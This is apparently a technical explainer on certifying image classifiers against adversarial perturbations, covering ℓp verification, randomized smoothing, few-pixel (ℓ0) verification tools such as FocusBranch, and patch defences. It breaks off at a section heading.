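# Certifying neural networks against threats beyond ℓp perturbations: what can be verified and what cannot yet

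## What a robustness certificate proves, and why most cover ℓp balls

A neural network that classifies images can change its output when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's groups independently described this effect in 2013, and Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The best-known defence, adversarial training, generates these examples during training and trains the network to classify them correctly. It works well against the attacks people have tried, but that doesn't rule out a stronger one, and many defences that looked good when published later failed.

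A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's answer stays correct for every input in a given set, so no attack limited to that set can succeed. Some certificates have a small, stated probability of error.

The threat model describes which changes an adversary or the environment may make to an input, such as a sticker on a road sign or a tilt of the camera. The perturbation set is the mathematical set of changed inputs that the certificate covers, for instance all images that differ from the original only inside one square of 20 by 20 pixels. The specification gap is the difference between this set and the changes that occur in the world, and because of it a correct proof can still cover the wrong set.

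Most published certificates cover an ℓp ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original. The ℓ∞ norm measures distance by the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels.

### The verification problem

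A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j on input x, y for the correct class and S for the perturbation set. The verification problem is to find

m* = min [ f_y(x) − f_j(x) ], over all x in S and all classes j ≠ y.

The difference in brackets is the margin of the correct class over a rival. If m* is positive, the network predicts the correct class for every input in S. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) states the problem this way for ℓp balls, but the formula does not require S to be a ball.

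The formula requires the correct label y, which is known for test images but not for inputs in deployment. A deployed system can therefore prove only that its answer would stay the same across S. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network can receive a certificate for an answer that is confident but wrong. Certified accuracy, the usual measure, avoids this problem because it is computed on labelled data. It is the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also carry a certificate.

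A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which can mean either that the network is not robust or that the method is too imprecise to prove that it is. These guarantees are deterministic, whereas a probabilistic method may issue a false certificate, with a probability that the user sets in advance, often 0.1%.

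Soundness is also limited in practice because most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers round them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that the verdict on a case extremely close to the boundary can depend on the numerical details of how the software runs the network.

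### Bounding the margin: a worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which could be the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two hidden neurons that use ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The margin of the correct class over its only rival is

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5.

At the original input (0.6, 0.5), the margin is 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Does it stay positive if each coordinate can move by up to 0.2, that is, anywhere within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2?

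Interval bound propagation is the least computationally demanding way to look for a proof. It computes lower and upper bounds for every value in the network, layer by layer. Here x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, so their sum lies between 0.7 and 1.5 and their difference between −0.3 and 0.5. After the ReLUs, the first neuron lies in [0.7, 1.5] and the second in [0, 0.5]. The worst combination gives 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the method proves nothing. It hasn't found a counterexample either, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two neurons share their inputs. The sum is 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.4, and the difference is 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.8, so no input produces this combination.

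Linear relaxation keeps some of that information. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines, so that a linear function of the original inputs bounds the margin from below. The first neuron's input is always positive in this set, so that neuron simply equals x₁ + x₂. The second neuron's input, call it z, runs from −0.3 to 0.5, and over that range the line 0.625z + 0.1875 lies on or above the ReLU. Substituting gives

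m ≥ 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ − 0.6875,

whose smallest value, at (0.4, 0.3), is −0.05. The bound has improved from −0.3 to −0.05 and the case is still open.

Branch and bound finishes the job by splitting the problem on the sign of z:

- If z is at least 0, the second neuron equals x₁ − x₂ and the margin becomes 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1.
- If z is at most 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the margin becomes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2.

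Both halves are positive, so the network is robust on the whole set, and its true smallest margin is 0.1.

One split was enough here. With n neurons of undecided sign, the procedure may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases, although a good verifier rules out most of them early. α,β-CROWN, the tool that placed first in the 2026 competition, computes linear bounds on graphics processors, tunes them by gradient ascent, and uses the constraint from each split to compute the next round of bounds.

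Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Li and colleagues cite a further result that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact one would certify. Polynomial-time methods therefore give loose bounds on some networks. For a network of l layers with w neurons each, the survey lists running times on the order of l·w² for interval bounds and l·w³ for the linear inequalities above.

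### Certificates from votes and from slopes

Randomized smoothing does without an analysis of the network's interior. It makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. Let pA be a lower confidence bound on the probability of the winning class under the noise, and pB an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The vote then cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

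R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the input by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that give the winner a share pA of the original cloud, the winner's share falls most for the one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. For that classifier, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). The runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), and the two shares are equal when r = R.

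With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. R grows slowly as the classifier gives more of the noisy copies the same label. Even if it gave 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.99993, which limits R to about 1.9. More noise raises that limit but makes the images harder to classify.

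Smoothing works with almost any architecture and needs only enough memory to run the model, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, an otherwise critical paper. But it is slow because it has to run the model many times. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) report in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that researchers typically evaluate such methods on only 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, because the full set takes too long.

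Another construction limits how steeply the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. In the ℓ2 norm, a classifier whose scores have constant L keeps its answer within a radius of (winning margin)/(√2·L). With L = 1 and a margin of 0.9, that radius is again about 0.64, this time with certainty and after a single run of the network. L is hard to determine, however. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinarily trained network the bound is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of at most 1 and train for large margins.

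Smoothing and Lipschitz networks are certified defences, which modify the model or the prediction procedure to make certificates easy to obtain. Verification analyses a network without changing it. The distinction matters to anyone who already has a model, because a smoothing certificate covers the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, not the original network's answer on a single clean image.

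Certified training lies in between. It keeps an ordinary network architecture but includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss, so that the verifier can certify the resulting network. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds train the best networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their smoother, more continuous loss. Current methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training.

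Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that certified training can raise certified accuracy but lower accuracy on clean images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Their adversarially trained network classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72.41%. They estimated its certified accuracy at about zero from only the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. A second network of the same architecture, which learned from the first and from interval bounds, reached 79.21% clean accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, the drop in clean accuracy was larger, from 73.55% to 53.69%.

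### Why the ball became the standard

The original motive was perceptual. A person rarely notices a very small change to every pixel, so a classifier's answer should survive it. The ball also suits the mathematics. For p of at least 1 it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and linear bounds work well on convex sets. A single number, ε, describes its size. And the smallest value of a linear function over the ball has a closed form:

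min (w·x + b) = w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

In the worked example, the linear bound equals 0.35 at the original input. Its coefficients sum to 2 and the radius is 0.2, so its minimum follows directly as 0.35 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.05. A verifier repeats this step for many neurons and subproblems, and each repetition takes more computation if the set has no such formula.

The need to compare results may also have kept researchers working on ℓp balls. Once papers reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, a new method needed results at the same radii to show progress. Li and colleagues say they concentrate on ℓp adversaries because the methods for them are well developed and can be extended to other threats.

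### Whether ℓp certificates are worth having

Critics object that the ℓp ball does not describe any real attacker. Mangal and colleagues, who defend ℓp certification, fairly summarize the objection that the threat model is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a real adversary may rotate an object or cover part of it, and has no reason to stay inside a small ball. But it also gives the adversary control of every pixel that reaches the network, which someone standing beside a road with a sticker does not have.

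Their main reply is that ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. This seems right, because a classifier that fails after an invisible change is faulty whether or not an attacker would exploit it. But meeting the requirement currently lowers clean accuracy, by twenty points at 8/255. Mangal and colleagues answer that no trade-off exists in principle, because if images of different classes lie at least 2ε apart, some Lipschitz function classifies them all correctly and robustly. Their argument shows that such a function exists but doesn't provide a way to train it.

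Mangal and colleagues also argue that general similarity of meaning has no formal definition. A second neural network could be used to decide whether two images show the same thing, but an attacker might fool both it and the classifier, and any certificate that relied on it would be unsound. This is a good argument against trying to certify "everything a person would see as the same". It has less force against narrower sets, such as rotations of at most ten degrees, which can be defined by a formula. Mangal and colleagues count this in favour of ℓp research, because work on rotations often places the rotation parameters in a small ball and reuses the existing tools. This is probably their most useful point for threats beyond ℓp.

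The same paper explains that a model's expected certified accuracy on clean inputs is a lower bound on its accuracy against any adversary who stays within ε, provided that differently labelled inputs are at least 2ε apart and the true label never changes within ε of an input. Accuracy against a fixed list of attacks does not provide such a bound.

Cullen and colleagues replied two years later that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They argue that an input may already be adversarial when it reaches the system. Such an input can sit in the middle of a region where the model's answer is constant, and the system will then certify the wrong answer. They add that published certificates can help an attacker, who learns from them where not to search.

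Their other main argument is that an attacker can switch norms. In an image with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. For the radius of 0.64 computed above, that is about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it is about 0.4/255, less than one brightness step, so the certificate doesn't rule out an attack that changes every value by one step.

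These criticisms are about what a buyer would infer from the word "certified", not about the theorems, and on that point Cullen and colleagues have the stronger argument. If an attacker has changed an image by less than ε, a certificate at the changed image guarantees that the network would have given the original the same answer. It guarantees nothing if the attacker changed the image by more than ε, or if the network was already wrong about the original. Brau and colleagues, who favour certification, wrote in October 2026 that no current approach comes close to certifying correctness during use.

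### How far ℓp certification has come

The models behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark in the VNN-COMP 2026 report are a useful point of comparison. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained convolutional networks with a mixture of interval bounds and adversarial training, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The first three rows of the table show results from that benchmark, and the rest show the strongest comparable figures from other recent work.

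| Data and perturbation set | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled at the time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 (wider network) | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | not given | Melis and colleagues |
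| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 (SortNet) | 54.84% | 40.39% | not given | Melis and colleagues |

A timeout counts as a failure to certify, so the true share of robust images at 2/255 lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The gap widens quickly with network size. A wider version of the same network classified more clean images correctly (85.37%), but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, with 14.33% of cases unsettled. The verifier spent nearly 400 hours of computing on images it never settled. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two, but we can't tell from these results.

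Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Plain interval training, the oldest method in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy when carefully tuned, and their own method adds about half a point. SortNet does better at this radius, but it is a specialised design with a Lipschitz constant of 1, not an ordinary ReLU network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned the leading methods over the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. They found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii. Certified accuracy has improved more at 2/255, from 55.99% with plain interval training to about 66%.

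Results in the ℓ2 norm look better and reach larger models, but they cover a different set of perturbations from ℓ∞ results. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. A smaller version, trained with extra synthetic images, certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by less than one brightness step, so this result isn't comparable with 66% at 2/255 in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, the largest model certified 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1.

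Smoothing still does better at the larger radius if a small probability of error is acceptable. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 45.0% at radius 1 and 28.0% at radius 2 for an established combination of smoothing and adversarial training, and smoothing methods that use diffusion models score higher still. Transformers, the architecture behind most current large models, lag behind convolutional networks in deterministic certification, partly because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of none certified at comparable radii.

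### Four questions for any other threat

The ℓp ball makes an awkward baseline for other threats. It has the most mature methods and, for most purposes, one of the least realistic sets. A certificate for stickers or rotations may certify fewer images and still be worth more, so certified accuracy alone cannot rank them. Four questions allow a fairer comparison:

1. Is the set written exactly? For an ℓp ball the answer is always yes. For "fog" or "a paraphrase", someone must first choose a formula or a list, and the certificate inherits that choice.
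2. Is the method sound for ordinary networks, or does it work only for a certified defence? An owner who cannot retrain or replace a model needs a method that works on it unchanged.
3. How large a model does it reach? A seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a model with two billion parameters on ImageNet are both current results, from different methods with different guarantees.
4. Does the set match the real threat? It may leave out changes that occur, or include many that never do, and the second error has a cost as well, because the network must then give up accuracy to resist changes that nobody will make.

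## Changes to a few pixels

Someone who can edit an image file may change a handful of pixels completely instead of changing every pixel a little. The set that describes this attack is the ℓ0 ball. For a budget of ε pixels, it contains every valid image x for which

(number of pixels v with x_v ≠ x*_v) ≤ ε,

where x* is the original image. The changed pixels can take any colour. A pixel of a colour image counts once, however many of its three colour values change. Some attack papers count the colour values separately, so their budgets aren't comparable with the ones below.

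An ℓ∞ certificate implies little about robustness to large changes in a few pixels. The two-pixel network from the previous section has a margin of at least 0.1 as long as neither input moves by more than 0.2. But if an attacker sets x₂ to 0 and leaves x₁ at 0.6, the margin falls to 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the answer changes.

The ℓ0 "norm" is not a true norm, because doubling the size of a change doesn't double the number of changed pixels. The set of images with at most ε changed pixels isn't convex either. If one image differs from the original only in the first pixel and another only in the second, their average differs in both, so it lies outside the set for ε = 1.

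The ℓ0 ball is a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of ε pixels, and the number of pieces grows quickly with ε. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ choices of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ of six. A verifier that checked a million choices per second would need four weeks for five pixels and ten years for six.

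### One bound for the whole set

The linear function that a relaxation produces is easy to minimise over the ℓ0 ball. For each pixel, the verifier computes the most that changing that pixel alone could lower the function. It then subtracts the ε largest of these amounts from the function's value at the original image.

Suppose an image has eight pixels and the budget is four. The linear bound equals 1.5 at the original image, and each pixel can lower it by the amount shown (the numbers are only for illustration):

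| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest decrease | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The largest amounts, for pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, add up to 1.60. The bound is 1.50 − 1.60 = −0.10, so the case remains undecided. In 2020, Xu and colleagues included this top-ε bound in auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for bound propagation.

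The bound is exact for a linear function even though the set isn't convex, because a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) showed in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* that this hull is the part of a stretched ℓ1 ball that lies inside the box of all valid images. The stretched ball alone gives much worse bounds, even though it has almost the same volume as the hull in high dimensions. The minimum over the ball depends on ε times the single largest decrease, which in the example is 4 × 0.50 = 2.00 instead of 1.60.

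The top-ε bound loses precision in the earlier layers, where the verifier computes a single range for each hidden neuron that covers every choice of pixels. As ε grows, more ReLUs have inputs of undecided sign, and the linear function itself becomes loose.

### Covering many choices at once

Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, splits the problem instead. If a network's answer stays the same under arbitrary changes to 30 particular pixels, it also stays the same under changes to any five of them, so one proof covers all 142,506 ways of choosing five pixels from the 30. The images in which those 30 pixels take any value and the others keep theirs form a box, which ordinary ℓ∞ verifiers can already handle.

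What remains is to find sets of pixels, called blocks, such that every choice of ε pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, give a small example with the pixels {1, 3, 7, 8}. These four pixels form six pairs, and three triples cover them all:

- {1, 3, 7} covers the pairs 1–3, 1–7 and 3–7.
- {1, 3, 8} covers 1–3, 1–8 and 3–8.
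- {3, 7, 8} covers 3–7, 3–8 and 7–8.

Two triples are not enough, because any two share a pair and so cover only five pairs. Three pairs appear twice in the list above, and a verifier repeats some work for each overlap. For most sizes, nobody knows the smallest possible covering.

If the verifier can't verify a block, Calzone covers that block with smaller ones and runs the verifier on those. For blocks of ε pixels, it uses an exact solver, which makes the method complete. The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents each undecided ReLU as a yes-or-no variable.

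Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) improved the coverings in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*. Projective geometry gives very small coverings, but only for certain numbers of points, which don't include 784. Their tool, CoVerD, starts with a geometric covering of a much larger set, picks 784 of its points at random to stand for the pixels, and deletes all other points from every block. Every choice of pixels is still inside some block, although the blocks differ in size. For five pixels, these coverings are on average 15% smaller than a well-known lower bound for blocks of equal size, while Calzone's were 8.4 times as large as that bound.

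A run on one MNIST image with a budget of four pixels shows the trade-off between using fewer blocks and using blocks that are easier to verify. One candidate covering had 292,561 blocks with an average of 34 pixels, and another had 137,561 blocks with an average of 41. In a trial on random blocks, the verifier proved 94% of those with 34 pixels but only 66% of those with 41. CoVerD therefore chose the covering with more but smaller blocks. It made 659,326 calls to the verifier, about one for every 24,000 possible sets of four pixels, and finished in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors without using the exact solver. On average, CoVerD proved robust cases 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

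Both tools lost precision inside each block because they let all 34 pixels change, although the attacker can change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box bound with the top-ε bound, restricted to the block's pixels. This made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on CoVerD's hardest benchmarks.

A covering also produces hundreds of thousands of similar queries about the same image, so a verifier may be able to reuse parts of proofs. After proving one query, it can widen the ranges of the neurons in a middle layer as long as the remaining layers still give the right answer. If the ranges for a later query fit inside these widened ranges, called a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

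In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (August 2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues tested proof sharing on 750,000 queries per network. The results varied widely. On a large MNIST network trained for certified robustness to patches, templates settled 98.6% of the queries and more than halved the running time. On CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, they settled none, and the template policy of earlier work made verification up to 14% slower. Templates can fail because different choices of pixels can leave different ReLUs undecided, and a template that allows for all of them is too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues saw similar trends for patches of 2 × 2 pixels. Their tool, FastCert, tries templates on 200 sample queries first and drops them where they don't save time. On average, it was only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier policy.

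### FocusBranch: nodes and levels

In Calzone and CoVerD, all ε changed pixels have to lie in one block. FocusBranch, a tool Deng and colleagues released in November 2026, drops this requirement. Its basic unit is a node, made up of a focus set S and a level l. The node covers every image in the ℓ0 ball that has at most ε − l changed pixels outside S. If an attacker changes ε pixels, at least l of them must therefore be in S.

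With S = {1, 3, 7, 8}, level 2 and a budget of four, an image with changes at pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to the node because only two of those pixels are outside S, while an image with changes at 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not because three are outside.

The minimum of a linear function over a node also has a closed form. The verifier takes the l largest decreases inside S, then the ε − l largest among all the remaining pixels. In the eight-pixel table, the first step picks pixels 1 and 7 (0.20 + 0.15) and the second picks pixels 2 and 4 (0.50 + 0.45). These sum to 1.30, so the bound is 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.20. This is positive, so the verifier has proved the node, although the bound for the whole ball was −0.10.

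However, the troublesome choice {2, 4, 5, 6} still belongs to other nodes, such as the one with focus set {2, 4} and level 2, where the same linear function again gives −0.10. Splitting helps only because the verifier computes a new linear function for each node. In the {2, 4} node, at most two changes can fall outside pixels 2 and 4, so many hidden neurons have narrower ranges, the straight lines fit the ReLUs more closely, and the new bound may be positive.

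FocusBranch splits an undecided node in one of two ways:

- If the focus set is larger than the level, it covers the focus set with smaller blocks and keeps the level. The node ({1, 3, 7, 8}, 2) becomes three nodes at level 2, whose focus sets are the three triples listed earlier.
- If the focus set has exactly as many pixels as the level, it adds one pixel and raises the level by one. In an image of eight pixels, the node ({1, 3}, 2) becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each pixel that could join the pair.

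A node at level ε with ε focus pixels can't be split further, and the exact solver decides it.

The second kind of split can save a lot of work. With a budget of five on an MNIST image, a proof for the node ({v}, 1) settles all of the roughly 15.5 billion choices of five pixels that include pixel v. If the verifier proves 700 of the 784 single-pixel nodes, any successful attack must use only the remaining 84 pixels, so the next level has 3,486 pairs to check instead of 306,936.

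Whether starting at a low level saves time depends on the network and the image, so a planner decides for each case. It samples nodes of many sizes at every level and records how many the verifier can prove and how long each takes. It then picks the starting level and block sizes with the lowest predicted total time. Starting at level 0 gives auto_LiRPA's top-ε bound as the first step, and starting at level ε gives CoVerD with the improved bound, so both earlier methods are special cases. On one MNIST network at ε = 5, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 cases. It proved 56 when Deng and colleagues allowed only the first kind of split and 49 when they allowed only the second.

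### How many images FocusBranch can certify

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Six were fully connected, with each neuron taking input from the whole previous layer, and seven were convolutional, with neurons that take input from small windows. Most runs were limited to 30 minutes on four graphics processors. FocusBranch verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidate cases, or 87.8%.

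A candidate is an image that the network classifies correctly and for which nobody has found an attack within the budget. Counting only candidates is a fair way to measure a verifier, since no sound tool could certify the other images. But it makes the rate much higher than certified accuracy, which counts all test images. The table shows both for the 11 networks that Deng and colleagues tested on 100 images each. The last column is an average over the networks, calculated from the team's counts.

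| Changed pixels (ε) | Candidates | Verified | Share of candidates | Share of all 1,100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 100% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% | 58.3% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% | 33.4% |

For two networks at ε = 5, the verification rate was much higher than the certified accuracy. A convolutional MNIST network classified 94 of 100 images correctly, and attacks existed for 27 of those. FocusBranch verified all 67 others, giving a verification rate of 100% but a certified accuracy of 67%. A Fashion-MNIST network classified 83 of 100 images correctly, with known attacks on 34. FocusBranch verified 34 of the other 49, giving a verification rate of 69.4% and a certified accuracy of 34%. The remaining 15 images timed out, so the true share of robust images is between 34% and 49%.

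The fall at ε = 6 occurs because more images have known attacks and because the verifier runs out of time on 279 of the 646 candidates. On one Fashion-MNIST network, it proved only four of 47 candidates robust.

Larger networks and colour images are harder still. Deng and colleagues tested the two hardest cases only at ε = 3, on ten images each. On the largest network, with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of the ten MNIST images robust and took 13 minutes on average. The CIFAR-10 network classified nine of its ten images correctly. Four of those nine had known attacks, and FocusBranch proved four of the other five robust. Certified accuracy is therefore 40%, but ten images are too few for a reliable estimate.

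At ε = 5, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 candidates, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the top-ε bound and 100 for the original CoVerD. Part of the gap to the original comes from the short time limit, since the original CoVerD evaluation allowed five hours per image. FocusBranch can also check many nodes in one batch on each processor, which CoVerD can't do. Deng and colleagues ran a further comparison, mostly at ε = 5 and 6, on one processor with all parallel computation switched off. FocusBranch verified 432 cases and the improved CoVerD 352. FocusBranch was still well ahead on fully connected networks (292 to 197) but slightly behind on convolutional ones (140 to 155).

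The new way of splitting helps fully connected networks, but the advantage on convolutional ones comes mainly from batching. In a convolutional network, a bound on a hidden neuron often depends on only a few pixels. At a low level, the attacker can still place some changes anywhere, and in the worst case puts them on those pixels. The planner therefore almost always starts at level ε, where FocusBranch works like the older tool. Five of the six fully connected networks also had adversarial training against ℓ0 attacks, which generally makes verification easier.

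Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA out of the comparison because it reported some images as verified even though attacks within the budget were known. The top-ε bound is sound, but the code assumed that every input value lies between 0 and 1, whereas these networks can take rescaled inputs.

### Voting on random subsets of pixels

A certified defence can handle far larger models. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) adapted randomized smoothing to the ℓ0 ball. Their method keeps k randomly chosen pixels in each copy of the image and marks the others as missing, instead of adding noise. The vote works as before.

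The certificate follows from a short argument. Suppose an attacker changes ε of the d pixels. If a random subset contains none of them, the network receives the same input as before and casts the same vote. The expected share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most the probability that the subset contains a changed pixel, which is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ε, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the winner's share, estimated with a safety margin, is greater than 0.5 + Δ, no change to ε pixels can alter the result.

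With d = 784, k = 45 and ε = 8, Δ is about 0.378, so the winning class needs about 88% of the votes to be certified. At this k, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 11 pixels, because Δ passes 0.5 at 12. Keeping fewer pixels raises this limit but gives the network less information. The vote's accuracy on MNIST test images fell from about 97% at k = 45 to about 32% at k = 5.

More than half of the MNIST test images were certified for at least eight pixels. On ImageNet, the median was 16 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a typical input. FocusBranch has not verified networks close to the size of those used for ImageNet, and even on MNIST it certified at most 55 of 100 images at six pixels. But its proofs are certain and apply to an ordinary network.

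Levine and Feizi's method requires a network trained on images with missing pixels. Black is a valid colour, so it can't stand for "missing". They therefore encoded each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0), which changes the network's input layer.

Prediction also requires many runs of the network, each of which gives one vote. Certifying eight pixels with 99.9% confidence takes at least 54 votes, and 54 are enough only if they all agree. If the winner's true share is 90%, just above the threshold, certification takes roughly 1,800 runs per image. Deng and colleagues consider this extra computation the main drawback of such defences. Later work has nevertheless applied the same kind of vote to patches and changed words.

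### Who could make these changes

The ℓ0 ball models an attacker who can edit the digital image and wants to change as few pixels as possible, but it models physical attacks poorly. A certificate for six pixels covers every 2 × 3 rectangle, but a sticker on a road sign usually fills far more of the picture. The ℓ0 ball also includes scattered combinations of pixels that no sticker could produce, and these account for nearly all of the verification work. For example, an MNIST image has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ choices of four pixels but only 729 positions for a 2 × 2 patch.

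## Stickers and other adversarial patches

A sticker changes many pixels, but all of them in one place. In the patch threat model, the attacker picks a position in the image and controls every pixel inside a region of fixed size there, usually a square. The pixels outside keep their values. The perturbation set is

S = ⋃ₗ { valid images that equal x* outside the square at position l },

where x* is the original image and l runs over all positions. In 2017 Tom Brown's group showed that an attacker can print such a patch and attach it to an object, and Kevin Eykholt's group later made networks misread stop signs with small stickers.

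Once the patch's position is fixed, the set of possible images is a box, as it was for the blocks of pixels in the previous section. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet, a patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of the image and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. That is far fewer cases than scattered pixels produce, but each box is much larger because all 1,024 pixels in the patch can vary at once.

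*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) shows why this threat calls for proofs. It tests two published defences that look for suspicious regions and then blank or smooth them. Under a standard attack with a 42 × 42 patch in a corner, ImageNet classifiers got 78% of images right with one defence and 56% with the other. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 14% and 13% respectively.

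### Counting the bands a patch can touch

The previous section's vote over random subsets of pixels also works against patches, but badly. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include part of the patch 46% of the time, whereas a 2 × 2 block at a random position overlaps it only 25% of the time. A block also gives the network a coherent piece of the picture.

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) got their best results with vertical bands. Their network receives s neighbouring columns of the image, with everything else marked as missing, and votes for a class. An image w pixels wide has w such bands, one starting at each column, because a band that runs off the right edge continues on the left.

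A patch m pixels wide touches a band s pixels wide if the band starts in one of the patch's m columns or in one of the s − 1 columns before it. The attacker can therefore change at most m + s − 1 votes. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead over the runner-up by at most two, so the attacker can't overturn a lead of more than 2(m + s − 1) votes.

On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a 5 × 5 patch can change 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 votes when each band is four columns wide. If every band votes for exactly one class, 25 of the 32 votes are enough for a certificate, because the lead is then at least 18. The method counts all 32 votes instead of sampling them, so the certificate holds with certainty.

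Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 5 × 5 patches, with 83.8% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% of images against 42 × 42 patches, with 44.6% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is low because the network receives only a narrow strip of the image at a time.

### Two rounds of masks

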